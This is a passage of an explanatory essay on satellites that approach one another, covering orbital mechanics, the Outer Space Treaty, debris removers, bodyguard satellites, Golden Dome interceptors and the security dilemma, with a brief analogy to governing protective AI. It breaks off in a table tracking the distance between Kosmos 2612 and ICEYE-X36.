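# Satellites that can protect or attack, and what their governance teaches about AI built for protection

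## How satellites approach one another, and the law that applies

Rendezvous and proximity operations (RPO) are manoeuvres that bring one space object close to another and keep it there. Operators use them to inspect, refuel and repair satellites, and hope to use them to clear debris. Governments argue about these manoeuvres because a weapon could reach its target in the same way. States have not agreed on a legal definition of RPO, and specialists define "rendezvous" slightly differently. In *RPO Activities*, Samson (2026) defines it as two objects deliberately coming close together at a planned time and place. In *Space security governance*, a chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook, Raju (2026) uses the word for manoeuvres in which the objects physically connect. Samson's broader definition is more useful because a satellite can do a lot of work, or damage,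 without touching anything.

### Orbits and delta-v

Most of the relevant traffic is in two regions. Low Earth orbit extends up to about 2,000 km, and satellites there travel at 7 to 8 km per second and circle the planet in about two hours or less. Geostationary orbit is a ring 35,786 km above the equator. Satellites there move at about 3 km per second and take a day to circle the planet, so each stays above one point on the ground, which suits television and communications. These figures come from Reesman and Wilson (2020), a primer for policymakers on the physics of conflict in orbit, written for the Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit adviser to the US government.

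Unlike an aircraft, a satellite cannot turn by pushing against air or slow down without losing height. It is in free fall around the Earth, and gravity fixes the speed of a circular orbit at v = √(μ/r), where r is the distance from the Earth's centre and μ is a constant for the Earth's gravity. Mass does not appear in the formula, so a shoebox-sized satellite and a space station at the same altitude move equally fast. Any change of speed changes the orbit, and a satellite that stopped would fall to Earth.

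Engineers therefore measure a manoeuvre by its delta-v, the change of speed it requires, in metres per second. A satellite launches with enough propellant for a limited total, and every burn uses some of it. Changing the plane of an orbit takes an especially large delta-v. Tilting a circular orbit by an angle θ requires 2v sin(θ/2), where v is the orbital speed, or about 133 m/s for a single degree at 500 km. Reesman and Wilson put the lifetime delta-v of the smallest satellites, called CubeSats, at 100 m/s or less. They also describe a geostationary satellite that ended up in a plane 17 degrees off the intended one after its launch in 2018. Correcting the error used about 40 per cent of the satellite's lifetime delta-v.

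Catching up with a satellite further along the same orbit takes less propellant, and the pursuer does it, counterintuitively, by braking. This drops it into a lower orbit, where it moves faster and gains ground, and a second burn then lifts it back. The manoeuvre is called phasing. Reesman and Wilson work through a case at 500 km with the target on the far side of the Earth. Catching up from behind takes at least about 18 hours, because a braking burn of more than about 115 m/s would send the pursuer into the atmosphere. The pursuer could instead climb to a higher, slower orbit and let the target come round to it, which takes as little as four hours but uses much more propellant. In geostationary orbit, most commercial operators use a few metres per second to change position and accept a wait of up to several weeks.

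So a long-range approach is slow, and anyone with good radars and telescopes can watch it. The last part can be quick. Reesman and Wilson point out that once a satellite shares its target's orbital plane and regularly passes it at, say, 100 km, a small burn is enough to close the distance.

### From distant tracking to capture

An approach begins on the ground, where radars and telescopes track the target whenever it comes into view. Analysts combine the observations into a catalogue and use it to predict the target's position. The operator then matches the target's orbital plane, preferably by launching straight into it, and phases, moving its satellite along the orbit until the two craft are in the same part of it.

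The approach then proceeds in steps, each with less room for error. *Horizon-Dependent Tube MPC for Elliptical-Orbit Rendezvous Under Mass Uncertainty* (2026), a design study for a guidance system, has the chasing craft close from 300 km to about 10 km with a new command every 600 seconds. The interval drops to 300 seconds from there to 100 m, and to 3 seconds for the final run to contact. *Mission-Centric Requirements Analysis of Model Predictive Control in Spacecraft Rendezvous* (2026), which takes its scenario from the European debris-removal project ADRIOS, uses intervals of 120 seconds between 10 km and 300 m and 10 seconds over the last 150 m. The exact figures are design choices, but the interval has to shrink because the safe corridor to a docking port narrows like a funnel, and a craft that corrected its path too rarely would drift out of it between commands.

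Inspection takes place somewhere within the last few hundred metres. The craft holds still relative to the target, or flies around it, while its cameras record the target's condition and motion. The last stage is capture, with a docking mechanism or a robotic arm. ESA's *New tests for rendezvous and docking interoperability* (2026) describes laboratory trials in which a camera system found its position from black-and-white markers on a model satellite and guided the approach down to a few centimetres. In a separate test, a docking mechanism took over at four centimetres. A dead satellite or spent rocket stage usually has no such markers, and it may be tumbling.

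### Why software flies the last stretch

Controllers on the ground can plan the tracking and phasing stages, where hours pass between decisions. Close approach and capture depend much more on software aboard the spacecraft. Signal delay, the usual explanation, is by itself a weaker reason than it first appears, at least near the Earth. A radio signal takes about 0.24 seconds to reach geostationary orbit and return, and only milliseconds for low orbit, according to *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026). Video encoding, routing between ground stations and command authorisation add to the delay, but according to the same study, direct remote control is still practical for difficult tasks in low orbit, provided there is contact.

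Contact with the ground is often the harder condition to meet. A satellite in low orbit passes over any one ground station in roughly ten minutes, after which the link drops until another station or a relay satellite picks it up. An operator who began a capture at the wrong moment would lose the link halfway through.

The remaining reason for autonomy is that a person watching delayed video is bad at making fast, local corrections to a spacecraft's motion. *Space AI* (2025), a survey of uses of artificial intelligence in space, finds autonomy most valuable for these corrections, which include steadying the relative motion, compensating for small misalignments and keeping a safe separation. Software can make them without choosing the target or deciding whether the mission should go ahead. Under a common arrangement called supervised autonomy, people approve a plan and the spacecraft carries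 it out within limits on speed and force.

### Three early American tests

In April 2005 the United States launched two small spacecraft, four days apart, to test autonomous approach. The Air Force's XSS-11 weighed about 100 kg. Kleiman (2005) reported in *Cutting edge micro satellite achieves milestones* that it carried an onboard manoeuvre planner and met the spent upper stage of its own rocket at distances between 1.5 km and 500 m. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *XSS-11 Micro Satellite* (2011) gives its purpose as exploring future military applications "such as space servicing, diagnostics, maintenance", and it was meant to go on to other dead or inactive American objects.

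NASA's DART mission went worse. (The name stood for Demonstration of Autonomous Rendezvous Technology; NASA later reused it for a mission that struck an asteroid.) DART was meant to approach a working satellite called MUBLCOM without help from the ground, so its designers gave it no means of receiving commands. According to NASA's *Overview of the DART Mishap Investigation Results*, one satellite-navigation receiver measured velocity with an error of about 0.6 m/s. The error kept upsetting the craft's estimate of its own position, the software restarted the estimate about every three minutes, and the thrusters fired repeatedly to correct faults that did not exist. Controllers could see the propellant running down but could not intervene.

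DART then had to pass through an imaginary sphere with a radius of 6.3 metres to switch on its accurate distance measurement, and it missed by less than 2 metres. From then on it had an accurate bearing on MUBLCOM but not an accurate range. When the two collided, DART was closing at 1.5 m/s, while its navigation data showed it 130 metres away and retreating. The collision-avoidance software had come on more than a minute earlier, but it relied on the same faulty data. Both craft survived, but DART met none of its 14 requirements for close operations.

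Two years later, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran Orbital Express. A servicing craft called ASTRO and a client called NextSat launched together and practised separating, meeting and exchanging parts. ASTRO pumped propellant across, moved a battery with its robotic arm and, in the final test, chased NextSat from 7 km away, circled it and captured it. *In-space satellite servicing tests come to an end* (Clark, 2007) reports that a failure in ASTRO's sensor computer nearly ended the mission in May. The two craft drifted almost four miles apart before controllers worked out a path back, after which ASTRO completed the approach and docked by itself. Controllers also stepped in briefly during the last capture to line up the docking ports, and DART's design would have allowed neither intervention.

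DARPA's *Orbital Express* (2007), a fact sheet from before the launch, lists both military and commercial benefits of the same hardware. Refuelling would let American satellites change orbit to counter concealment on the ground and give them "tactical agility".

### Civilian uses and anti-satellite weapons

Servicing has since become a business, though a young one. In July 2026 a SpaceX rocket launched Northrop Grumman's first Mission Robotic Vehicle, a craft for refuelling satellites and extending their lives (Jewett, 2026, *SpaceX Launches Northrop Grumman's First Mission Robotic Vehicle*). According to *The Counterspace Surge* (Samson and Brett, 2026), two Chinese satellites docked and undocked during the second half of 2025 and probably transferred fuel, although China has said nothing about it publicly. Other planned uses include inspecting satellites that have stopped working, replacing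 failed parts, assembling large structures in orbit and pulling debris down.

Approaching and capturing a satellite is hard even when everyone involved wants it to succeed. The American company Katalyst Space sent a craft called LINK to raise the sinking orbit of NASA's Swift telescope. In August 2026, Low (2026), in *NASA Updates Next Steps for Commercial Swift Boost Mission*, announced that LINK would not attempt the capture because it could not control its orientation properly. By late September, Smith (2026), in *Swift Rescue Mission May Not Have Succeeded, But No Regrets*, expected LINK to fall back into the atmosphere within a day.

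An anti-satellite weapon (ASAT) is any system used to disable or destroy a satellite, and most kinds never go near one. The Secure World Foundation's *2026 Global Counterspace Capabilities Report* (2026), an annual survey by a space-policy foundation, covers 13 countries and sorts the means of attack into five categories:

- Direct-ascent weapons are missiles that climb from the Earth and strike without entering orbit.
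- Co-orbital weapons go into orbit first and then manoeuvre to the target.
- Electronic warfare jams a satellite's signals or imitates them.
- Directed-energy weapons, such as lasers, can dazzle or damage sensors.
- Cyberattacks go after the computers in the satellite or on the ground.

Combatants in current wars have used only methods that do not physically destroy satellites. Tests of destructive methods, however, have left 6,904 catalogued pieces of debris, 2,773 of them still in orbit.

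According to Reesman and Wilson, a missile can reach low orbit in less than ten minutes and geostationary orbit in less than five hours. A co-orbital weapon may be launched months or years before anyone uses it, and it is better than a missile at following a target that tries to escape. It can ram the target at very high speed where their orbits cross, or it can match the target's orbit and approach slowly, as a repair craft would. A repair craft could attack in the second way, so satellites like Orbital Express are dual-purpose, meaning they are designed for a harmless task but able to harm another object.

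### What the 1967 treaty requires

The main law is the *Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities of States*, usually called the Outer Space Treaty, which opened for signature in January 1967. Three of its articles are relevant to satellites that approach others.

Article IV forbids states to place nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit, but it does not mention conventional weapons there. The omission seems deliberate, because the next paragraph of the same article bans testing "any type of weapons" on the Moon and other celestial bodies. A satellite with a gun, a jammer or a grappling arm therefore does not breach Article IV by being in orbit. This matters now because the American missile-defence plan, Golden Dome, includes space-based interceptors, which Raju notes would be the first weapons any state had openly deployed in orbit.

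Article VI makes each state internationally responsible for its national activities in space, including those of private companies, which it must authorise and continually supervise. If a company's servicing craft interferes with a foreign satellite, the foreign government can take the matter up with the company's government.

Article IX requires states to act "with due regard to the corresponding interests" of other states, though Samson observes that each actor interprets "due regard" for itself. The article also requires a state to consult before any activity that it has reason to believe would cause potentially harmful interference with the peaceful activities of others. The state planning the activity is the first to judge whether it would cause such interference, so a government that considers its inspection flight harmless can conclude that it need not consult anyone. The other government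 may request a consultation, but the article sets no deadline for a reply.

Raju points out that no rule of international law explicitly requires a state to give notice of an approach or to keep a minimum distance. Operators differ widely on what counts as too close. Reesman and Wilson suggest that the operator of a geostationary satellite might accept another satellite 50 km away, while the operators of a crewed station might want 150 km. Samson and Brett (2025) report in *U.S. Military and Intelligence Rendezvous and Proximity Operations Fact Sheet* that American satellites have often approached Chinese ones without prior arrangement. They found no evidence that any American approach had damaged or disabled a satellite.

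Some AI systems now raise a similar difficulty. A system that finds software flaws for its owner to repair could find the same flaws for an intruder, and it may do much of the work without a person approving each step. People outside the organisation running it can observe some of what it does but have little evidence of its purpose. States have faced this problem in orbit for decades, with capable machines, few rules and rivals who do not trust one another. Their experience can help test ideas for governing protective AI, meaning AI that is deployed to prevent harm but could also be used to attack.

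## When a protective satellite is also a weapon

Diplomats often call a satellite "dual-use" to mean that someone could turn it into a weapon. The term also has an older, more ordinary meaning, and confusing the two makes it hard to tell what people are worried about. Azcárate Ortega (2022), a lawyer at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, distinguished the two meanings in a presentation to a UN working group in Geneva.

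In her usage, a dual-use object has both military and civilian functions, either simultaneously or at different times. Navigation satellites, for example, guide both ships and bombs. A dual-purpose object is designed for a harmless task, such as removing debris or repairing satellites, but could be repurposed to harm another space object. She took the terms from the law of targeting, where an object's "use" is what it does now and its "purpose" is what its owner intends it to do later.

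Governments fear that an enemy will attack a dual-use satellite because soldiers rely on it, which would also cut off the banks and ships that depend on it. With a dual-purpose satellite, they fear that it will be used as a weapon. Some objects could be both dual-use and dual-purpose. A communications satellite with thrusters could in theory ram another satellite, but Azcárate Ortega considers this unlikely because it would be impractical and very costly.

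In *A Lexicon for Outer Space Security*, Azcárate Ortega and Samson found no definition of a space weapon that all states accept. Some states would include any object in space "produced or converted" to damage or disrupt other things. "Produced" covers purpose-built weapons, but "converted" is harder to apply to a servicing craft, which can ram a satellite without new parts if its operator sends different commands. Azcárate Ortega and Samson avoid this problem by counting any satellite as a co-orbital weapon if someone uses it to strike another, whatever its designers intended. That is sensible, but it means a debris remover becomes a weapon only when it attacks, which is too late to help the target.

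Some governments do not accept the distinction between dual-use and dual-purpose, and neither term has a fixed meaning in international law. According to Simonen, Ayala Arboleda and colleagues (2026), in *Journal of Autonomy and Security Studies*, states disagree on whether they need a definition of space weapons.

### Debris removers and bodyguards

A debris remover with a robotic arm is an almost perfect example of a dual-purpose satellite. It is meant to seize dead objects and pull them down, but an arm that can hold a spent rocket stage can also snap off an antenna. Some UN delegations call such equipment "capability neutral", meaning that it endangers nobody by itself. Azcárate Ortega agrees, and thinks governments fear these craft because they cannot tell what the operator intends, even when the operator is fairly open about it.

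Bodyguard satellites are harder to classify. A bodyguard stays near a valuable satellite to protect it from others that approach. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Report Highlights Global Trend Toward ‘Bodyguard’ Satellites* reports that four countries have said they are planning or building them. France announced in 2019 that it wanted patrol satellites armed with lasers. In 2024 it joined a three-year, $6.5 million European project for a bodyguard that could respond to a threat "with a robot or laser". Japan plans to launch a prototype by 2029. India said in March 2026 that it would fly one before the end of the year. Germany's first space security strategy, published in November 2025, calls for agile bodyguards that can both inspect an adversary's systems and act against them.

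A bodyguard satellite with a laser is a weapon with a defensive job rather than a dual-purpose craft, because its designers mean it to interfere with other satellites. The laser need not destroy anything, and the Secure World Foundation describes French and German interest in lasers as non-destructive. A bodyguard that carried only cameras would be closer to an ordinary inspection craft. Samson, quoted in Breaking Defense's *As more nations seek counterspace chops, GPS jamming also rises*, gives this difference little weight. If the four countries build these satellites, she said, "they will have a co-orbital counterspace capability".

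She is probably right, because a bodyguard satellite must be able to approach another country's satellite and interfere with it without permission, whether or not it waits for proof of an attack. The last part of an approach can be quick, so a guard that waits for proof may act too late, but one that acts sooner may disable a craft that had come only to take pictures.

The clearest link between debris removal and guarding is a commercial proposal. In October 2026 Astroscale, a Tokyo company that develops debris-removal craft, proposed adapting its technology for a fleet of bodyguards (Pultarova, 2026, *Astroscale proposes fleet of 'bodyguard' spacecraft to protect satellites from orbital attacks*). About two weeks earlier, a Russian satellite had approached a commercial radar satellite without prior arrangement. Astroscale had relevant experience from a 2024 mission in which its craft inspected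 a spent Japanese rocket stage at close range. Its head of defence, Alex Godfrey, said it could build a bodyguard in less than three years (Кадук, 2026, *Российская угроза на орбите*). Two days after Pultarova's article, Faleti reported that the company had also won a British defence contract (2026, *Astroscale Wins £15 Million UK Contract alongside New Space Security Agreement*).

Godfrey was offering a new spacecraft, and his three years are the time it takes to carry skills and designs over from one product to another. They are weak evidence of how fast an operator could turn a debris remover already in orbit against someone, which could take an afternoon or be nearly impossible, depending mostly on where the craft is. A suspicious government could still take his offer as an admission, from the people who build debris removers, that the technology adapts easily.

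### Interceptors in orbit

The space-based interceptors planned for Golden Dome would be satellites that ram a ballistic missile in the first minutes of its flight, while its engines are still burning. The US Air Force first set up a programme for this in 1961, and the Brilliant Pebbles project of the 1980s closely resembled the present design. *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (Lair, Lewis and Stein, 2026) calculates how many interceptors such a system needs, using a method that Gregory Canavan and Edward Teller developed in 1990.

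Satellites in low orbit do not stay above a launch site, so when a missile goes up, nearly all of them are too far away to reach it. As a rough illustration, suppose an interceptor flies at 4 km per second and has 150 seconds to reach the missile, so it can cover a distance r of 600 km. If the interceptors are spread evenly over a sphere of radius R = 6,870 km (an altitude of about 500 km), the share within range is about r²/4R², or one in 520. Stopping ten missiles launched together would take more than 5,000 interceptors.

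A real constellation could improve on this by favouring the latitudes of the launch sites. Halving the time available would still quadruple the number of satellites needed, because the formula squares the time. Lair and colleagues therefore treat the missile's burn time as a key factor. Their constellations range from several thousand interceptors to tens of thousands, with upfront costs of tens to hundreds of billions of dollars. The owner would also have to keep replacing satellites as they fell out of orbit.

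A fleet of that size would be much better at attacking satellites than at stopping missiles. An interceptor has only a couple of minutes to reach a missile in powered flight. A satellite in low orbit circles the Earth every hour and a half on a predictable path, so an attacker can wait until an interceptor is well placed. An interceptor able to change its speed by 4 km/s could even climb to geostationary altitude, which takes about 2.4 km/s from low orbit, although its power supply and guidance would have to last for hours. It would also need a sensor able to find targets much cooler and dimmer than a burning rocket. The interceptor is still a purpose-built weapon, defensive against missiles and probably able to hit satellites as well. It isn't dual-purpose in Azcárate Ortega's sense, because nobody designed it for a harmless task.

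The cost estimates look wildly inconsistent, partly because they describe different things:

| Estimate | What it covers |
|---|---|
| $161–542 billion | Space-based interceptors, in a 2025 letter from the Congressional Budget Office that Raju cites |
| $175 billion | The whole system, according to President Trump in May 2025 |
| $185 billion over 10 years | The Pentagon's programme, according to its head, General Michael Guetlein, in March 2026 |
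| $1.2 trillion over 20 years | A system that fully carries out Trump's original order, according to the Budget Office in May 2026 |

Guetlein says outside estimators do not understand his design. His claim is hard to assess because the Pentagon has refused to brief the Budget Office on the design, according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026).

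In September 2026 Guetlein described a more modest plan than the president's order had implied. The first stage, due by 2028, would link existing systems to defend against small attacks, either by "rogue" states or against national leaders. The second, due by 2035, would rely on newer technology. The interceptors are still early in development. Twelve contractors competing for $3.2 billion in prizes had passed ground tests by August, and flight tests begin in 2027.

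Funding is also uncertain. Congress set aside $5.6 billion for the interceptors in July 2025. For the next year the administration asked for most of Golden Dome's money through reconciliation, a procedure that lets a Senate majority pass budget bills without the other party's votes, but by September the Senate majority leader thought such a bill was unlikely. In November a Republican-led Senate committee cut the $17 billion request in its draft spending bill, saying that reliance on reconciliation "threatens" the programme (Lawrence, 2026, *Appropriators slash Trump’s $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill*). The programme's deputy director replied, in effect, that work was continuing on money already committed (DefenseScoop, 2026, *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues*). At the end of 2026 the United States is paying for prototypes, and no one knows whether it will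 ever buy a constellation.

### Moving asteroids

In 1994 the astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro argued that anyone able to turn an asteroid away from the Earth could also turn one towards it. They thought such misuse might well be more likely than the rare natural disaster the technology would prevent, and they opposed building it before astronomers had found an asteroid that needed deflecting. In September 2022 a NASA spacecraft showed that deflection was possible when it struck the small asteroid Dimorphos and shortened its orbit around a larger companion by about half an hour.

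Physics partly supports their argument. A push along an asteroid's path changes the time it takes to circle the Sun, so the effect builds up with every orbit. After a time t, a change of speed Δv has shifted the asteroid by roughly 3 × Δv × t. Moving it by one Earth radius over ten years, in either direction along its path, takes a change of only 0.7 centimetres per second.

Near misses also vastly outnumber hits. A device that can shift an asteroid by n Earth radii can put roughly n² times as many asteroids on a collision course as would have hit the Earth naturally. (This ignores the Earth's gravity, which makes the planet a slightly bigger target.) The Moon is 60 Earth radii away, so about 3,600 asteroids pass within that distance for every one that hits. Diverting the furthest of them into the Earth takes 60 times the push needed to shift an asteroid by one Earth radius.

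Aiming an asteroid is much harder than deflecting one, though. A defender only needs it to miss, while an attacker has to hit a planet that moves its own width in about seven minutes, and has to be far more accurate than that to hit one country and spare another. This would take repeated corrections over several years, while observatories around the world tracked the asteroid, and any other state with the technology could push it off course again. A government with nuclear missiles has no use for such a weapon. The remaining danger is a fanatic or a serious blunder at a time when only one party can move asteroids.

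Asteroid deflection is dual-purpose in the ordinary sense, but it falls outside Azcárate Ortega's definition, which covers only harm to other space objects. If deflection were used as a weapon, the victims would be on the ground.

### Is the capability itself a threat?

By one line of reasoning, all these systems are alarming whatever their owners intend, because protecting and attacking take the same hardware. An operator can switch quickly from one to the other, and the target cannot tell which is coming until it is too late. A cautious government must therefore prepare for an attack. Soviet planners worried about the American Space Shuttle for much the same reasons.

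The claim about hardware is mostly true. Gentle capture is very difficult, as shown when the LINK mission had to give up on NASA's Swift telescope, but an attacker does not need to be gentle. It can succeed by bending a solar panel or setting the target spinning. But a working satellite, unlike a spent rocket stage, may be able to dodge.

How quickly an operator can switch depends on the orbit. At 500 km, changing orbital plane takes so much propellant that a debris remover with 500 m/s of delta-v could change its plane by less than four degrees over its lifetime, which leaves most satellites at that altitude out of reach. In geostationary orbit, most working satellites lie in nearly the same plane, so a servicing craft could visit one target after another using little propellant. It would have to move between them slowly, however, and after the first attack every operator in that orbit would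 be watching it.

The craft's slow approach gives the target some warning. But tracking reveals little about why the craft is coming, so a government can have weeks of notice and still not know whether to worry.

A more damaging objection is that a debris remover makes a poor weapon. It is expensive, everyone can see it, and it can deal with only a few targets. A jammer on the ground doesn't need a rocket. Azcárate Ortega and Samson note that jamming is generally reversible and hard to trace, and that cyberattacks are relatively cheap, while a physical strike is fairly easy to trace. Armed forces seem to prefer jamming and cyberattacks. Nobody in a current war has sent a repair craft to break a satellite, but Breaking Defense reports that jamming is spreading both inside and outside armed conflicts, and Samson and Brett count 161 cyber operations against the space sector in the Russia–Ukraine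 war between February 2022 and March 2025.

A decent reply is that jamming stops when the jammer is switched off, and some attackers will want permanent damage. A state planning a major war might care about a handful of satellites, such as those that detect missile launches from geostationary orbit, and a few attacking craft would be enough for those. A servicing craft also has an innocent reason to be near its target months before an attack. This narrower argument gives a government good reason to worry about servicing craft near its few irreplaceable satellites, but little reason to treat every debris remover in low orbit as a weapon.

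Preparing for an attack is also different from striking first. Azcárate Ortega interprets the law on striking first strictly. A state may not treat an object as a military target merely because someone could repurpose it. There must be a reasonable probability that someone will. Force in self-defence must also be a last resort, close in time to the threat and proportionate to it. Having a robotic arm does not by itself make a satellite meet any of these conditions. The law still allows a worried government to track the craft, move its own satellite or build a bodyguard satellite.

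### The security dilemma

Those precautions can make matters worse. When one state arms to protect itself, its neighbours cannot be sure of its motive, so they arm too. The first state ends up no safer, or less safe, even if nobody wanted to attack anyone. The political scientist John Herz named this the security dilemma in 1950. Robert Jervis added in 1978 that the dilemma is severe when defensive weapons look like offensive ones and attacking is easier than defending.

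Orbit nearly meets both conditions. A bodyguard satellite resembles the craft it guards against, and satellites are fragile and follow predictable paths. India's programme shows how the spiral begins. In 2024 a neighbouring country's satellite reportedly came within a kilometre of an Indian one, and the Secure World Foundation traces India's interest in bodyguards to that incident, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The neighbour will soon have to consider an Indian satellite that can come just as close and perhaps do more.

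Golden Dome extends the dilemma to nuclear weapons. Russia and China deter an American attack by being able to retaliate. No foreseeable shield would stop either country's full arsenal, but a shield might stop the few missiles left after an American first strike. Chinese planners can therefore see preparation for war in a defence that Washington considers leaky. Guetlein's modest first stage may not reassure them, because Trump's order of January 2025 also called for defence against "peer" adversaries, and planners have to consider what the system could become.

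Their governments reacted much as the theory predicts. A Russian official said that Golden Dome had ended any hope of cutting long-range nuclear arsenals, and that Russia might need more and better nuclear weapons in response. China urged the United States to abandon the project. In a joint statement in May 2025, Russia and China accused the project of turning space into "an arena for armed confrontation", and China repeated the objection in a white paper that November. Raju, who collects these reactions, points out that both countries distrusted American missile defence well before Golden Dome, particularly after the United States announced in 2001 that it was leaving the treaty that limited such defences.

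She cautions that China and Russia were already modernising their nuclear forces, so Golden Dome may give them an excuse for weapons they would have built anyway. She is more confident that it will complicate arms-control talks and give other countries a reason to copy it. If they did, rival fleets of interceptors could shoot at each other, and in a crisis each side would have a strong incentive to fire first. Golden Dome also puts American allies in an awkward position. Several of them have led UN talks on responsible behaviour in space, but Canada, whose defence minister wanted to join Golden Dome, was the only one of them to take a public position on it in 2025.

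Lair and colleagues think the American interceptors would provoke a dangerous response without providing a dependable defence, because Russia and China could easily field effective countermeasures. Supporters of the programme could answer that the security dilemma assumes both sides want only to be safe, and that if one side is planning an attack, the other's restraint invites it. India may have been right to want a bodyguard satellite, but not if the satellite that approached in 2024 was only observing. A government therefore has to judge what the other side intends, and in orbit much of the evidence is how its satellites move.

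## How states signal and read intent in orbit

When a government sees an unfamiliar satellite approaching one of its own, it wants to know what the satellite can do, what it is doing, and what its operator intends to do next. These questions of capability, conduct and intent require different evidence, and many arguments about close approaches start when someone treats evidence of one as proof of another.

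A satellite's conduct is easier to establish than its capability or its operator's intent. Radars and telescopes follow its path, and analysts can roughly date each burn from the change in its orbit. Capability is harder to establish, as when Russia launched a group of satellites in April 2026 and declared them only as military, according to *Checkmate?*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI. Outsiders could follow the satellites' movements without knowing what they carried. Intent is the hardest to establish, because tracking data doesn't show it directly and it can change after launch. Observers infer it from the satellite's conduct, what they know of its hardware, the operator's record and what the operator discloses.

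### What makes a signal credible

The operator of an approaching satellite can always announce that it means no harm. This is weak evidence because a hostile operator would make the same announcement. Probability theory puts the point exactly:

odds of hostility after a signal = odds before × P(signal if hostile) / P(signal if harmless)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an observer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that an approaching craft is hostile. If harmless operators always promise good behaviour and hostile ones do so 90 per cent of the time, hearing the promise lowers the chance of hostility only from 10 to 9 per cent. Suppose instead that 80 per cent of harmless operators publish an exact flight plan in advance, but only 10 per cent of hostile ones do, because publishing it would spoil their surprise. Seeing the plan lowers the chance of hostility from 10 to about 1.4 per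 cent.

In 1997 the political scientist James Fearon described two ways for a government to send a costly signal. It can sink costs, by taking a loss up front, or tie its hands, by arranging to take a loss later if it breaks its word. In orbit, an operator sinks costs when it spends propellant on a roundabout but safer path. It ties its hands when it publishes a flight plan that anyone with a good radar can check.

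A signal is reassuring only if a saboteur would have to give up more to send it than a photographer would. An operator that burns much of a satellite's propellant to reach a target must badly want to be there, but it would burn the same amount whether it planned to photograph the target or sabotage it.

### What an operator can disclose

The most basic disclosure is registration. Under the Registration Convention of the 1970s, a state that launches a satellite gives the UN its launch details, its basic orbit and its "general function", which the state can describe very broadly. Yuri Knutov, a Russian military commentator interviewed by Кадук, complains that Western military and intelligence satellites often pass as civilian Earth-observation satellites. The same weakness affects every country's entries, because nobody inspects a satellite before its owner registers it.

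General Assembly resolution 62/101 invites states to add to a satellite's register entry "any useful information relating to the function of the space object". Peter Martinez reminded delegates of this when he delivered the Secure World Foundation's *Statement to the Open-ended Working Group* (2026). The group is a UN body, open to all member states, on preventing an arms race in outer space. A detailed entry is a better signal than a vague one because the satellite's behavior can show it to be false. For example, a satellite registered for weather observation has no reason to chase other satellites. The foundation also suggests that states use these entries to mark satellites that provide essential civilian or humanitarian services. That could help protect them in a war, though it would tempt governments to mark satellites that their armies also use.

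Article XI of the Outer Space Treaty covers more than the register. Under it, states agree to share the nature, conduct, locations and results of their activities "to the greatest extent feasible and practicable", and the UN passes the information on. The Secure World Foundation sees this as an existing channel for announcing servicing missions and close approaches, and prefers it to national websites because every government would receive the information without having to look for it. However, the words "feasible and practicable" make it easy for a military operator to send nothing.

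Advance notice of a manoeuvre is more useful than either kind of filing because it gives the target's operator time to ask questions, point cameras or move away, all of which an attacker would rather avoid. How useful it is depends on whether the sender usually keeps its word. China says it notifies other countries of spacecraft re-entries and possible collisions, and in 2023 it agreed to tell the Philippines about rocket launches. Raju reports that Chinese rocket debris has kept falling in Philippine waters, and that in August 2025 the Philippines was still asking for better warning of where it would land.

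Operators can also publish images and tracking data after a mission. Outsiders can use these to check the operator's account, but the operator decides what to leave out.

A craft's path can signal intent. Engineers call an approach passively safe if the craft would miss its target even if its engine failed at any moment. Errors in orbit build up mostly along the direction of flight. A craft whose orbit averages δ metres lower than its target's moves ahead by 3πδ, or about 9.4δ, metres each orbit, so a 10-metre error in height becomes a 94-metre error in position in an hour and a half. A careful operator keeps its craft separated from the target vertically and sideways by giving its orbit a slightly different shape and tilt. The craft then spirals around the target's line of flight and passes at a safe distance even if it stops working.

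A craft sent to ram or grab its target has to leave a passively safe path first, and a well-placed observer may see it do so. Jamming, dazzling and eavesdropping all work from a passively safe distance, so staying on such a path doesn't rule them out. A slow approach is also ambiguous. It gives the target time to react and makes an accidental collision less violent, but a hostile craft with a robotic arm would also have to approach slowly.

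### Kosmos 2612 and ICEYE-X36

In October 2026 the Russian military satellite Kosmos 2612 approached ICEYE-X36, a commercial radar satellite, without its operator's agreement. ICEYE-X36 weighs about 90 kg and images the ground by radar, which works at night and through cloud. Space Scout's *Russian Military Satellite Flies Within Kilometer of American Satellite Supporting Ukrainian Military* (2026) describes it as one of more than 70 satellites belonging to ICEYE, a company founded in Finland. This satellite is registered in the United States. ICEYE expanded an agreement with Ukraine's defence ministry in January 2026, but a Ukrainian official could not confirm that his country used this satellite, according to Novelly's *Russia nears U.S. satellite, raising alarm about intent* (Axios, 2026).

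Kosmos 2612 was among the satellites Russia launched that April. America 2.0's tracking page, *Space War Watch* (2026), reports that five of them burned a good deal of propellant in May to enter the orbital plane of ICEYE-X36. One passed within 2.5 km of ICEYE-X36 on 26 May, but none stayed there. Experts disagreed about whether this was deliberate. In Meduza's *Four Russian military satellites came within 13 kilometers of a radar satellite*, the astronomer Jonathan McDowell pointed out that many satellites use the band between 500 and 550 km. He added that a craft following ICEYE-X36 would have to stay within a few hundred kilometres of it, which the Russian ones were not doing. Marco Langbroek, a Dutch satellite tracker, thought it was probably a coincidence that one of the more than 40 ICEYE satellites in orbit had a Russian neighbour. In Supercluster, the analyst Greg Gillinger said he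 assumed the move was deliberate because changing plane takes so much energy.

Langbroek changed his mind in October. His blog post *KOSMOS 2612 and ICEYE-X36* (SatTrackCam Leiden, 2026) dates burns by Kosmos 2612 to 30 September and to 12, 15 and 16 October. Together, these burns matched the satellite's altitude, orbital period and orbital shape to the target's. Space Scout dates the first burn to 29 September and the second to 11 October. Analysts infer a burn by comparing orbital data from before and after it, which probably explains the one-day differences.

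The first burn raised Kosmos 2612 well above its target, and the second brought it most of the way back. The detour may have saved propellant. The Earth's bulge at the equator slowly turns the plane of most orbits at a rate that depends on altitude, so a satellite can wait at a different altitude until its plane lines up with its target's.

The companies LeoLabs and Vantor supplied the best later measurements. LeoLabs tracks objects by radar, and Vantor photographed both satellites from orbit. Novelly published Vantor's picture in *New image shows Russian approach of U.S. satellite* (2026).

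| Date in 2026 | Distance between the satellites | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 12 October | About 475 km | Commercial trackers, cited by America 2.0 |
| 15 October | More than 320 km | LeoLabs |
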